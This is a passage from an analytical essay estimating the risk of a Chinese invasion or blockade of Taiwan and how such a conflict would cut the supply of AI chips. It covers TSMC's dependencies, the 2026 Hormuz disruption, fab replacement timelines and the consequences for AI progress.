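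By October 2026, US officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Their main reasons were that the anti-corruption campaign had delayed military preparations and that Beijing wanted to see who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028. This assessment is more recent than any forecast in the table. It suggests that the prices for the end of 2027 were too high, but it is much less reassuring about later years.

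### Why the risk may not stay constant

Some Chinese officials hope that Taiwan's 2028 presidential election will bring in a government more open to unification. If the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term, Beijing may consider force more seriously. One US official expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty" in that case. In local elections in November 2026, the party doubled the number of local governments it controls, though local results don't reliably predict presidential ones. Two days later, China announced another coastguard patrol east of the island. It has publicised at least seven since June, and Taiwanese officials believe the patrols are practice for a blockade, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan condemns post-election Chinese coast guard patrol*.

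A yearly risk calculated from a 2027 deadline could therefore be too low for 2028 and 2029. For example, if the risk were 3 percent in 2027 and 8 percent in each of the next three years, the chance of an invasion by the end of 2030 would be about 24 percent. Applying the 2027 rate to all four years would give only about 11 percent.

Uncertainty about Xi's intentions is also a reason to expect the estimated risk to fall over time. Nobody outside Beijing knows whether he is determined to act soon, and each year without a war makes it a little less likely that he is. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 20 percent a year or zero. The risk for the first year is then 10 percent. After four years without a war, the 20 percent figure is much less likely to be right, and the risk for the fifth year is about 6 percent. The chance of war over the first four years is 30 percent, compared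 with 34 percent if the risk were a constant 10 percent a year.

Forecasters may already reason this way. In July 2025, a version of the invasion question on a "play" site run by Metaculus showed a 20 percent chance of an invasion by 2028, 30 percent by 2030 and 41 percent by 2035. If those were the forecasters' combined estimates, they expected the yearly risk to fall from about 9 percent before 2028 to about 3 percent in the early 2030s.

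This matters for the second half of premise 1, that a war could come before AI has matured. The purges have lowered the risk for the next year or so, which may be the most important period if AI advances quickly. If AI takes until the 2030s to mature, the years after the 2028 election matter too, and there is much more time for a war to interrupt AI's development.

### Would faster AI progress make war more likely?

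All these calculations assume that the risk of war doesn't depend on progress in AI. The essay on Taiwan war timelines takes a position close to this, because it predicts that China will act for reasons much older than AI. But AI could give Beijing a new reason to attack, and the need for chips could give Beijing a reason to hold back.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that China could have reason to attack Taiwan. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replies that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. He argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC. Ari Allyn-Feuer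 and Ted Sanders, who include war among the events that could derail transformative AI, also argue that rapid AI progress could provoke a strike.

The timing weakens this argument. A strike would not affect the chips already in American data centres, so it would come too late to undo a decisive lead. The temptation should be strongest earlier, when China expects to fall behind but is not yet sure it will. China would then have to risk war with the United States to prevent something that might never happen.

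The opposing argument, known as the silicon shield, is that China also needs Taiwan's chips, so a war that destroyed or isolated the fabs would damage China's own economy. In a broader version, the rest of the world's need for the chips also protects Taiwan by giving the United States a reason to intervene.

The shield's protection depends on how much China still buys. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports that China is speeding up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI. Those efforts and the proposed Chinese rule against using foreign foundries would both weaken the shield. Thompson wants to strengthen it by selling Nvidia chips to China and letting Chinese companies such as Huawei order from TSMC. He would also ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs, so that China could not easily replace what it buys.

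Thompson's two views are compatible because China would consider both countries' potential losses when deciding whether to strike. It would have more reason to strike the more the United States stood to lose, and less reason the more it stood to lose itself. Strict export controls could therefore increase the danger in two ways, by widening the American lead and by leaving China with fewer Taiwanese chips to lose. A rise in tension after new controls would not show which effect was stronger.

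Two other developments would be more informative. If China learned to make good AI chips at home and caught up in AI, both the shield and the reason to strike at an American lead would be gone. A rise in the risk of war would then suggest that the shield had been holding China back. If China kept buying from TSMC while the American lead widened, a rise in the risk would support Thompson's fear. Chinese exercises that rehearsed missile strikes on fabs would point to an attack meant to stop American AI, whereas a quarantine that let chips through would suggest that Beijing wanted to keep the trade going.

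So far there is little sign that either effect dominates. US intelligence names military readiness, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention as the factors in Beijing's decision. It does not list chips or AI, though chips may affect the chance of American intervention.

If Thompson is right, though, an average forecast understates the risk of war if AI progress is fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the chance of a war by 2030 is 30 percent if progress is fast and 10 percent if it is slow. The average forecast would be 20 percent, when the chance of war under fast progress is 30 percent.

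## How a conflict would cut the supply of AI chips

An invasion of Taiwan would almost certainly stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips, and a complete blockade would probably do so within weeks. A quarantine that let cargo through probably would not stop it. Premise 2 therefore holds for the most violent conflicts but is doubtful for milder ones, which Beijing may prefer. Some direct evidence supports this doubt. In 2026, the war between the United States, Israel and Iran disrupted the source of about a third of Taiwan's natural gas and most of its helium, yet TSMC's output rose.

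### What "90 percent" refers to

The familiar figure of 90 percent covers the most advanced logic chips, which process data, but not memory chips, which store it. Perfil's *Guerra en Irán pone en duda el suministro global de semiconductores*, a Bloomberg report in Spanish, gives it as TSMC's share. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips at more than 90 percent. These claims differ slightly because TSMC also makes some advanced chips in Arizona. However, it starts each new manufacturing process in Taiwan, where its engineers can work closely with the research teams.

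Taiwan's share is smaller under a broader definition, but the 90 percent figure is the better guide because AI processors need the finest processes. OECD's *The chip landscape* counts the capacity to make logic chips with any process finer than 20 nanometres, which includes several older generations. By that count, Taiwan's fabs could process 1.55 million wafers a month in September 2025, against 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China, so Taiwan's share was at most 56 percent.

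Other common figures describe the whole foundry market, which includes older kinds of chip. TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of that market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share at over 78 percent. Writers sometimes present such figures as a share of all semiconductors. For example, Yadav and Reason, in an online report on how Taiwan might protect its chip industry in an invasion, put Taiwan's share of all semiconductors at about 60 percent. The OECD data don't support that, since China has more capacity than Taiwan for power chips, analogue chips and older logic chips, and South Korea leads in memory.

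The 90 percent figure is too low for AI processors. TSMC is the only manufacturer of Nvidia's AI accelerators, and Nvidia supplies 60 percent of the computing power in the world's stock of AI chips, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Google and Amazon, the next-largest suppliers, also rely on TSMC. Intel and Samsung have the technology to make very advanced chips, and both brought 2-nanometre chips to market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those were processors for laptops and phones, and the whole industry is short of leading-edge capacity.

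The supply of AI chips probably depends on Taiwan about as much for advanced packaging as for manufacturing, though no figure for packaging is as well known. The Straits Times article reports that even chips made in the United States have to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC can't package enough chips to meet demand, and Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, finds that much of the overflow goes to ASE, another Taiwanese company. Until TSMC opens its planned packaging plants in Arizona, a blockade could therefore hold up even AI chips whose wafers were made elsewhere.

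### Which other suppliers a war would reach

South Korea is the most important supplier outside Taiwan and dominates production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It can also make about twice as much ordinary memory as either China or Japan. A war confined to Taiwan would leave South Korea's factories intact, but they also depend on imported fuel, and the country hosts American troops who might join the fighting.

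Japan is closer to Taiwan and more likely to become involved. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation", the legal condition for sending Japanese forces into action. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and much of the silicon that fabs use, and Micron has some of its largest memory factories there. If the war spread to both countries, even a fab in Arizona might be unable to get materials for its wafers or memory to go with its processors.

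The Dutch company ASML, well out of range of the fighting, makes the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which are needed for processes of 5 nanometres and below. But many of the machines it has already sold are in Taiwan. Yadav and Reason report that TSMC owns half of all ASML machines, though that figure probably refers only to the most advanced kind. ASML could keep building machines during a war, but it could not quickly replace the ones in Taiwan.

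### How production and deliveries could stop

A conflict could interrupt the supply of chips in at least seven ways. The table lists them roughly from least to most severe, with approximate times for a complete interruption.

| Cause | Time until supply falls | Recovery once the cause ends |
|---|---|---|
| No flights or ships for exports | Days | Days to weeks |
| No fuel for power stations | Two weeks to a few months | Weeks to months |
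| No imported gases or parts | Weeks to months | Weeks to months |
| No foreign engineers or software support | Weeks to months | Weeks to months, if suppliers return |
| Staff flee or refuse to work | Days to weeks | Weeks if they return, years if many do not |
| Damage to the fabs | At once | Months for minor damage, years for major damage |
| Diversion of output to China | At once for other countries | Depends on Beijing, or on an end to its control |

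Exports would probably stop first. Finished chips are small and valuable and usually travel by air. If China declared the airspace around Taiwan closed, or insurers withdrew cover for aircraft flying there, deliveries could end before any fighting began. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that security officials have warned Apple, AMD and Qualcomm that even a blockade could cut off the island's exports. But the fabs could keep working, and TSMC could store the chips until flights resumed, so its customers would face a delay rather than a permanent loss. A few protected cargo flights a week could probably carry most of the AI chips, but no airlift could bring in enough fuel for the island.

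Fuel is Taiwan's main weakness in a long blockade. The island imports about 97 percent of its energy. Miller reports in *Usines de puces électroniques* that gas provided 48 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2025, the year it closed its last nuclear reactor. Taiwan stores only about 11 days' supply of gas, whereas South Korea can store at least 52 days' worth.

The fabs might keep running after Taiwan's 11-day supply of gas ran out. TSMC uses about 10 percent of Taiwan's electricity, and power stations that don't burn gas produce about 50 percent. If the government cut off other users, it could keep the fabs going for as long as the coal lasted and the public tolerated blackouts. It could also ration gas from the first day. Halving gas use would make the 11-day supply last 22 days. However, fabs also need steady power. During island-wide power cuts in 2021, TSMC suffered voltage dips and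 had to use backup generators to avoid a stoppage.

TSMC would recover slowly from even a short stoppage because it has almost no spare capacity. Its fabs ran at 96.6 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (Qasim and Tyagi, *TSMC postQ*, 2026). If a power failure halted them for a month, running at full capacity afterwards would recover only about 3.5 percent of the lost output each month. Making up the loss would take more than two years unless TSMC opened new fabs.

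Shortages of gases and parts would take longer to have an effect. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and equipment, and it is hard to replace. Miller expected changing suppliers to take months, because a chipmaker must test and approve each new source. TSMC keeps a safety stock of helium and other special gases, but liquid helium slowly boils away, so no company can store it indefinitely. AI processors would probably be among the last products affected. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week*, expects that a helium shortage could lead chipmakers to favour AI chips over less profitable ones.

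Foreign engineers might leave at the first sign of war, as their governments told them to go home. Yadav and Reason suggest that the lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without someone to manage them. TSMC's own technicians do most of that daily work, so losing the foreign engineers would matter mainly when a machine developed a fault that local staff could not repair. Output would then fall gradually as faults accumulated. Equipment makers could withdraw software support much faster, but it is unclear how long a fab could run without it.

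TSMC's own staff would be much harder to replace, because much of what they know about running a process is not written down. Some might flee, some might have to report for military service, and others might refuse to work under bombardment or for an occupying power. Yadav and Reason thought an evacuation of key employees by sea was unlikely. Someone would have to identify the irreplaceable people in advance, and those people would have to agree to leave and, later, to return.

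Damage to the fabs could turn an interruption into a lasting shortage. Chipmaking equipment is so sensitive to dust and vibration that a nearby explosion could ruin a production line without destroying the building. An attack on a substation or a water plant could also stop a fab, but engineers could repair either much sooner than they could replace hundreds of precision machines.

If China captured the fabs in working order, it could send their output to its own companies, and other countries would lose the chips at once. But to keep production going, China would need TSMC's staff to stay and foreign suppliers to keep delivering. The US government has already stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, so Yadav and Reason doubt that an occupied TSMC could stay at the leading edge indefinitely. Chinese AI developers might still gain from a capture even if the world's total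 supply of chips fell, so AI progress could slow severely in America while speeding up in China.

### Would anyone destroy the fabs on purpose?

Some strategists have suggested that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its fabs if China invades. The threat is supposed to deter an attack by making the island less valuable to China. If China invaded anyway, destroying the fabs would at least keep China from capturing them.

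Yadav and Reason find the threat to destroy the fabs unconvincing. China wants Taiwan mainly for political reasons, so losing the fabs would probably not change its mind. Taiwan would be destroying the centre of its economy, perhaps while it still hoped to win, and Beijing could present itself as the side that had tried to save the island's industry. The United States would also have one less reason to help Taiwan. If Washington recommended demolition, the Taiwanese might conclude that help was not coming.

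They think it more plausible that Taiwan would disable key equipment as a last resort. Chen Ming-tong, while head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, hinted at something similar when he compared the industry to a hen that would lay no golden eggs for China. Taiwan could disable the equipment without demolishing the fabs, and could wait until capture was certain.

These are strong objections to demolition as a deterrent, but the fabs might still not survive an invasion. Fighting could damage them by accident, or China might attack them to hold back American AI, as Thompson fears. Demolition, sabotage and capture would have much the same immediate effect on buyers in the rest of the world. If Taiwan won or the two sides reached a settlement, though, a fab that lacked only some key equipment might reopen well before a demolished one.

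### What happened when the Strait of Hormuz closed

The Iran war tested two of these weaknesses, fuel and imported gases. Iran effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, which tankers must pass through to leave the Persian Gulf. Qatar, which had supplied a third of Taiwan's natural gas imports, told its customers that it could not meet its contracts. Taiwan's chipmakers relied on Qatar even more, buying nearly 88 percent of their rare gases, which include helium, from there in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

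In March, Tom's Hardware wrote in a headline that the blockade was "days away from crippling" Taiwan's chip industry. After an Iranian drone attack reduced helium production in Qatar, a Taipei Times columnist warned that chip output might take months to recover. But Miller thought a major chip shortage was unlikely. He expected higher prices and warned that a helium shortage was probable if Qatari exports did not resume after April.

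In April, TSMC told investors on its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it bought helium and hydrogen from several regions and expected no disruption in the near term, though it did expect to pay more for some chemicals and gases. The Taiwanese government had secured enough gas to last at least through May and was looking for more.

The disruption lasted much longer than that. In June, Taiwan's state energy company, CPC, expected Qatari gas to return no earlier than September (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). By July, the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). China had also temporarily banned exports of its own, which made replacements harder to find.

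None of this produced a visible fall in TSMC's output.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Share from high-performance computing | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 35.9 | 61% | 66.2% |
| April–June | 40.2 | 66% | 67.7% |
| July–September | 46.7 | 68% | 66.4% |

TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI processors, rose by about 45 percent between the first quarter and the third. Qasim and Tyagi found that higher prices were not hiding a fall in production. In the second quarter, TSMC shipped 4.8 percent more wafers than analysts had expected, at lower average prices. More expensive materials did not obviously hurt profits either. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell slightly in the third quarter, but Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that TSMC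 blamed this mainly on the start of 2-nanometre production. The company did not mention gas or helium in its prepared remarks when it presented its second-quarter results in July.

Sales of finished AI chips kept growing too. In November 2026, Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled from a year earlier. Because a leading-edge chip takes several months to make and package, many of the chips it sold that quarter must have been in production while Qatari supplies were disrupted.

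This is good evidence that Taiwan's chipmakers can survive the loss of their largest supplier. They either found other sources of helium faster than Miller's account of the approval process suggests or had enough in stock to cover the gap. AI chips are also so profitable that TSMC can outbid most other buyers for scarce materials. A quarantine that delayed some ships and raised the cost of others would resemble the Hormuz closure and would probably do little harm to chip production.

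A complete blockade of Taiwan would be far more severe than the 2026 closure of Hormuz, which put at risk about a third of Taiwan's gas, enough to generate roughly 16 percent of its electricity. Taiwan had 11 days of gas in storage then, but tankers from other countries kept replenishing it. A blockade would stop those tankers too, cutting off all of the gas and then all of the coal. It would also stop the American helium that replaced Qatar's, which also comes by sea.

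The Iran war did not test the other weaknesses, because TSMC could export its chips freely, its employees were safe, and foreign engineers could come and go. TSMC's success is therefore good evidence that it can get fuel and materials when other suppliers are available, but almost no evidence of how it would fare in an invasion.

### What China would lose

China would lose chips as well. Its regulators are considering a rule against having advanced chips made abroad, which would apply to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. This suggests that Chinese companies still have a use for TSMC. China could not quickly replace the lost chips at home, since it has about a quarter of Taiwan's capacity for logic chips below 20 nanometres, and its largest foundry, SMIC, has less advanced technology than TSMC. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, accounts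 for only a small part of the world's AI computing power.

The damage would extend well beyond AI. Bloomberg columnist Karishma Vaswani, summarised in Fakti.bg's *Blockade of Taiwan Strait Could Paralyze Global Economy*, notes that Taiwan is one of China's main trading partners and a key supplier to its electronics industry. Chinese factories that assemble phones and computers would run short of parts. If South Korea joined sanctions, these factories could also lose much of their memory supply, although China has the second-largest capacity for ordinary memory chips.

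In AI, though, the United States would probably lose more than China. American companies depend on TSMC for nearly all their processors, while export controls have already limited what Chinese companies can buy and pushed them towards domestic suppliers.

China might try to reduce its losses by letting through only the chips bound for its own factories. This could work in a quarantine, because Taiwanese exporters might accept Chinese inspections to keep their business. But in a blockade, Taiwan would have little reason to keep supplying the country cutting off its fuel.

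## How long it would take to replace Taiwan's production

If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the rest of the world could probably make about 40 percent of the prewar number of AI chips after three years. Production would take about five years to recover almost fully. Premise 3 holds if the fabs are destroyed, but not if a blockade leaves them intact and soon ends. Published estimates of the replacement time range from 20 months to 15 years, mostly because they measure different things.

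### From 20 months to 15 years

The shortest estimate, from a report cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The essay does not explain the figure, but it is very unlikely to be the time needed to replace TSMC's output with new fabs. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that building a single fab takes two to three years, according to Stratechery. The figure more plausibly refers to how long a rival with working fabs would need to match TSMC's technology. Even then, the rival might make only a small fraction as many chips as TSMC.

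The longest estimates date from 2022, when the podcaster Jordan Schneider interviewed two specialists about the sudden loss of Taiwan. One of them, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, thought new fabs in the United States, Japan and South Korea would take at least a few years to build. They would then have to reach a good yield (the share of chips that work). TSMC's yields are unusually good, partly because its engineers work beside specialists from ASML and other machine makers. If the war also removed the Taiwanese engineers, Breckenfeld expected the industry to be at least a decade behind. In his accompanying text, Schneider predicted that world chip output would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

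Output could fall that far only if most fabs outside Taiwan stopped too. American fabs alone have a large capacity for processes finer than 20 nanometres, which no fab had in the early 2000s. Schneider argued that Samsung and Intel could not make chips without Taiwanese inputs, and that replacing those inputs would take years. This argument has some merit. For example, Taiwanese companies make many of the substrates, the small circuit boards that carry finished processors. But Japanese companies make them too, so a shortage would probably reduce production outside Taiwan without ending it.

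Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade is harder to dismiss, because experience takes longer to acquire than machinery. But there is now some evidence that TSMC can transfer its skills. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* reports that yields at the company's first Arizona fab, which had not made any chips when Breckenfeld spoke, are comparable to those in Taiwan. TSMC sent Taiwanese engineers to help start the fab, so its success does not show that outsiders could have managed alone. But TSMC's Arizona operation now employs more than 3,500 people, and an invasion of Taiwan would not remove them. A decade therefore looks too long for replacing production that uses processes TSMC already runs abroad, but it may be about right for rebuilding the research behind future processes, which is still mostly done in Taiwan.

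Breckenfeld's own association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, published a much lower figure in 2021. Its *Study Identifies Benefits and Vulnerabilities of Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* estimates that replacing all of Taiwan's foundries would take at least $350 billion and three years. That is how long it would take to build the capacity, whereas Breckenfeld worried that new fabs might work badly for years after they opened. The estimate also predates the AI boom. TSMC has expanded a great deal since, and planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026 alone.

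Other forecasts are vaguer but closer to three years than to 15. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the loss of TSMC to delay transformative AI by a handful of years. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* calls replacing Taiwan's chips "nearly impossible" even over several years.

### What exists outside Taiwan

Foundries name each process generation with a figure in nanometres. The figure no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a lower number means a newer process. These are the main alternatives to TSMC's Taiwanese fabs at the end of 2026.

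| Manufacturer and place | Newest process | AI customers or partners |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm, with 3 nm planned for late 2027 | Nvidia, AMD |
| TSMC, Japan | 12 nm and older, with a more advanced plant planned | Few, since the first plant mostly serves makers of cameras and cars |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 nm | Nvidia in the past, as a second supplier |
| Samsung, Texas | 2 nm planned | Tesla |
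| Intel, United States | 2 nm class | Nvidia, which has agreed to work with it on AI chips |
| SMIC, China | 7 nm by 2022, working towards 5 nm | Huawei |

TSMC's Arizona site matters most because it can make existing AI chips without a redesign. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the first fab there has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024 and will make more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. The site has also begun making Nvidia's GB300, a leading AI processor (Saleem, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, 2026). The second fab should start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, and the third should make even newer chips by the end of the decade.

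TSMC's Arizona site is still small compared with its operations in Taiwan. TSMC gives no exact output figure and promises only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. When all the announced Arizona fabs are running, they should have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer processes. But TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab only on 4 December 2026 and has not said when the fab will start production.

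TSMC will use a new plant in Japan for more advanced chips than it first intended, according to Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025).

Samsung and Intel have the technology but struggle to win customers. In 2022, Samsung's foundry business was about a third of the size of TSMC's, and fewer than 60 percent of its advanced chips worked, compared with more than 80 percent of TSMC's, according to Aranca's *Impact of China–Taiwan Geopolitical Risks on Semiconductor Sector* (2022). American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis* puts Intel several generations behind TSMC as recently as 2024. Intel has since started selling 2-nanometre-class laptop processors, but selling large AI chips requires high yields as well as a new process.

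SMIC would be little help to buyers outside China. It has no extreme ultraviolet machines. *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that SMIC may be able to develop 5- and 3-nanometre processes without them, though perhaps not at a reasonable cost. A war would make those chips worth buying at almost any price for Chinese AI developers.

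To bring chip production home, the US government took a 10 percent stake in Intel in return for $8.9 billion in promised grants, and threatened tariffs to make TSMC expand in Arizona. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wants to move about 40 percent of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States. Current projects fall well short of that. Jacobs reports that they should raise American capacity by about half by 2030, but only to about 10 percent of the world's output.

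The shortage of AI chips may do more than fear of war to create alternatives to TSMC. Thompson argues in Stratechery that companies rarely pay to insure against a war that may never come. But they are already losing sales because TSMC cannot make enough chips, which gives them a reason to help Samsung or Intel become a serious competitor.

### Arizona's chips still go to Taiwan

In July 2026, TSMC was still packaging every Arizona-made die for Blackwell, Nvidia's current family of AI processors, in Taiwan, as James (2026) found in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. (A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer.)

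This should change in 2028 or 2029, when American packaging plants are due to open, according to Business News This Week's *The Missing Link in America's Semiconductor Revival Is Advanced Chip Packaging*. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Joseph Chen's *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (2026) describes a ten-year agreement for TSMC and Amkor to expand packaging there together. The federal government has been less helpful with packaging than with fabs, and cancelled $1.1 billion for a packaging research centre in Arizona.

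Intel could offer an alternative sooner because it already does advanced packaging in New Mexico and Oregon, according to La Tercera's *Por qué los chips para IA fabricados en EE.UU. deben viajar*. But Intel connects the dies differently from TSMC, so Nvidia would have to adapt its package and check that it survived heat and constant use before sending wafers to New Mexico. That might take a year, and Intel would then have to expand its lines. If Taiwan's plants closed in 2027, wafers from Arizona might pile up for months.

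### Moving a design to another manufacturer

A chip designer cannot send Samsung a design made for TSMC and expect the same chip. Each foundry has its own rules for the shapes it can print and the spacing between them, and its transistors behave differently. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* warns that logic chips from one manufacturer are therefore not direct substitutes for another's.

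| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Agree on capacity with the new foundry | 1–3 months |
| Redesign the circuits to its rules | 9–15 months |
| Make the masks, which carry the circuit patterns | 1–2 months |
| Produce and test the first wafers | 4–6 months |
| Correct any faults and repeat the test | 0–6 months |
| Raise yields and output | 3–6 months |

The total is between 18 months and a little over three years, which fits Thompson's judgement that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. In a crisis, engineers could shorten the redesign by working on several parts at once or leaving out features. They could do little to shorten manufacturing, because each wafer must go through hundreds of steps in order. A company that had prepared a Samsung or Intel version before the war could avoid most of this delay, but few companies want to pay for a second design they may never use.

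Moving a design between two fabs of the same company is much easier. A fab can also switch fairly readily between products that share a process, although *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a RAND study, argues that a fab set up for one leading-edge product cannot readily make another. TSMC's first Arizona fab has made chips for Apple, AMD and Nvidia, and TSMC could use more of its wafers for Nvidia by changing the masks. The fab would need different equipment to make Nvidia's 3-nanometre designs.

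### Building a new fab

TSMC's experience in Arizona shows how long it can take to build a fab in a country where a company has not built before. TSMC chose the site in 2020, and the first fab reached volume production in late 2024. The second has taken longer. When TSMC (2022) announced that construction had begun, it expected production in 2026. The building was complete in 2025, but Monica Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that equipment was not due to arrive until the last quarter of 2026. If production starts in the second half of 2027, the project will have taken almost five years.

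A war would give companies reason to move faster. TSMC left the second building without equipment for about a year, but in an emergency it could presumably have started installation as soon as the building was ready. TSMC plans to start production about a year after the equipment arrives, which may be a better estimate of the minimum time, at least where a suitable building already exists. It plans to bring equipment into its third Arizona fab in September 2027, so if a war began after that date, its second and third Arizona fabs would both be close to production.

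Machines would then become the main limit. ASML could send Arizona or South Korea the machines that Taiwan had ordered, but it would also have to replace those already lost. For example, if TSMC's Taiwanese fabs held as many advanced lithography machines as ASML could build in four years, replacing them would take four years even if no one else received any. ASML would need time to expand production because few companies can make the lenses and lasers it needs.

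Fabs also need nearby suppliers of chemicals, gases and spare parts. Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* suggests that copying Taiwan's supplier network in Arizona could take years or even decades. Decades seem unlikely, because several Taiwanese suppliers have already opened large facilities there. The first Arizona fab has also reached Taiwanese yields, which it would not have done without a working supply of materials.

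### Could older chips fill the gap?

AI companies might not have to wait for anyone to rebuild TSMC, because they do not need the newest process. Samsung and Intel are a generation or two behind at most, and chips from an older process can still train models. *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics*, by Yadav and Reason, gives densities of about 315 million transistors per square millimetre for a 3-nanometre process and 185 million for a 5-nanometre one. A chip of the same size on the older process would have about 41 percent fewer transistors. It would be slower and use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia's GB300 is made on a 4-nanometre process, which is already two generations old.

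AI companies could also outbid other customers for scarce manufacturing capacity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders once doubted that Nvidia would outbid Apple, because Apple's large profits depended on having chips for its phones. AI chips are now so profitable that Nvidia probably would. In Arizona, where Apple and Nvidia use the same fab, this could yield more AI chips within months if someone could package them.

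These arguments are right about the technology but overestimate the spare capacity. A post on the forum SemiWiki quotes a Deutsche Bank forecast that TSMC's share of the advanced foundry market would fall from 95 to 90 percent as customers looked for alternatives. All its rivals together would still have only about a ninth of its sales. Samsung's Texas plant, which the bank considered the most likely alternative, already has Tesla as a major customer. Outbidding phone makers would also free up less capacity than it once would have, because high-performance computing already brings in most of TSMC's revenue.

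Samsung's Korean fabs might not be available either. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC* reports one analyst's view that an invasion would also cripple South Korea's chipmakers. If so, the world would lose its main source of high-bandwidth memory, which even older AI chips need, as well as Samsung's foundries.

### How much supply could return

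A rough calculation can combine these constraints. Suppose TSMC's leading-edge output in Taiwan before the war is 100 units, of which 40 are AI chips. Arizona makes 5 units when the war begins, its next two fabs open roughly on time, and companies order further fabs immediately. Samsung and Intel contribute nothing to AI in the first year, while designers adapt their chips. After that, their output counts for less because of lower yields and weaker chips. AI companies obtain 80 percent of all available output.

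| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC outside Taiwan, units | 5 | 12 | 25 |
| Samsung and Intel, discounted units | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Obtained by AI companies, units | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| Share of pre-war AI chip supply | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Reasonable range | 3–12% | 20–55% | 50–100% |

These are yearly rates of production at each date, for buyers outside China. The low end for the first year allows for a lack of packaging. The range for the third year depends heavily on how much leading-edge output AI was already using. Sixteen units would be 27 percent of AI's prewar supply if it had been using 60 units, and 53 percent if it had been using 30, in which case there would be more phone and laptop chips to displace.

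All the figures are for a case in which Taiwan's fabs never reopen, factories in South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands keep working, and TSMC's staff in Arizona can run the company's processes without help from Taiwan. If Korean memory production stopped as well, the first-year figure would be close to zero and the third-year figure might be 10 percent. A war in 2030 would do less damage than one in 2027, because by 2030 Arizona should have more fabs and its own chip packaging.

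Comparing production with its level just before the war understates the shortage, because supply would otherwise have kept growing. If supply had been on course to double every year, production at 40 percent of the prewar level after three years would be 5 percent of what AI companies had expected to buy.

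## How far AI progress depends on new chips

If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, AI would keep improving through better methods, but probably several times more slowly than before. The main exception is a war that starts after AI systems can do most AI research themselves, when AI might keep improving at more than half its usual speed without any new chips. Premise 4 is therefore strong for a war that starts before then, but weaker for a later one.

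### How fast AI is improving

The size of a slowdown is easiest to express through the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, explains how it measures time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, estimates how long each one takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour time horizon may need much less than two hours for a task that takes a skilled person two hours. It also may not be able to do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

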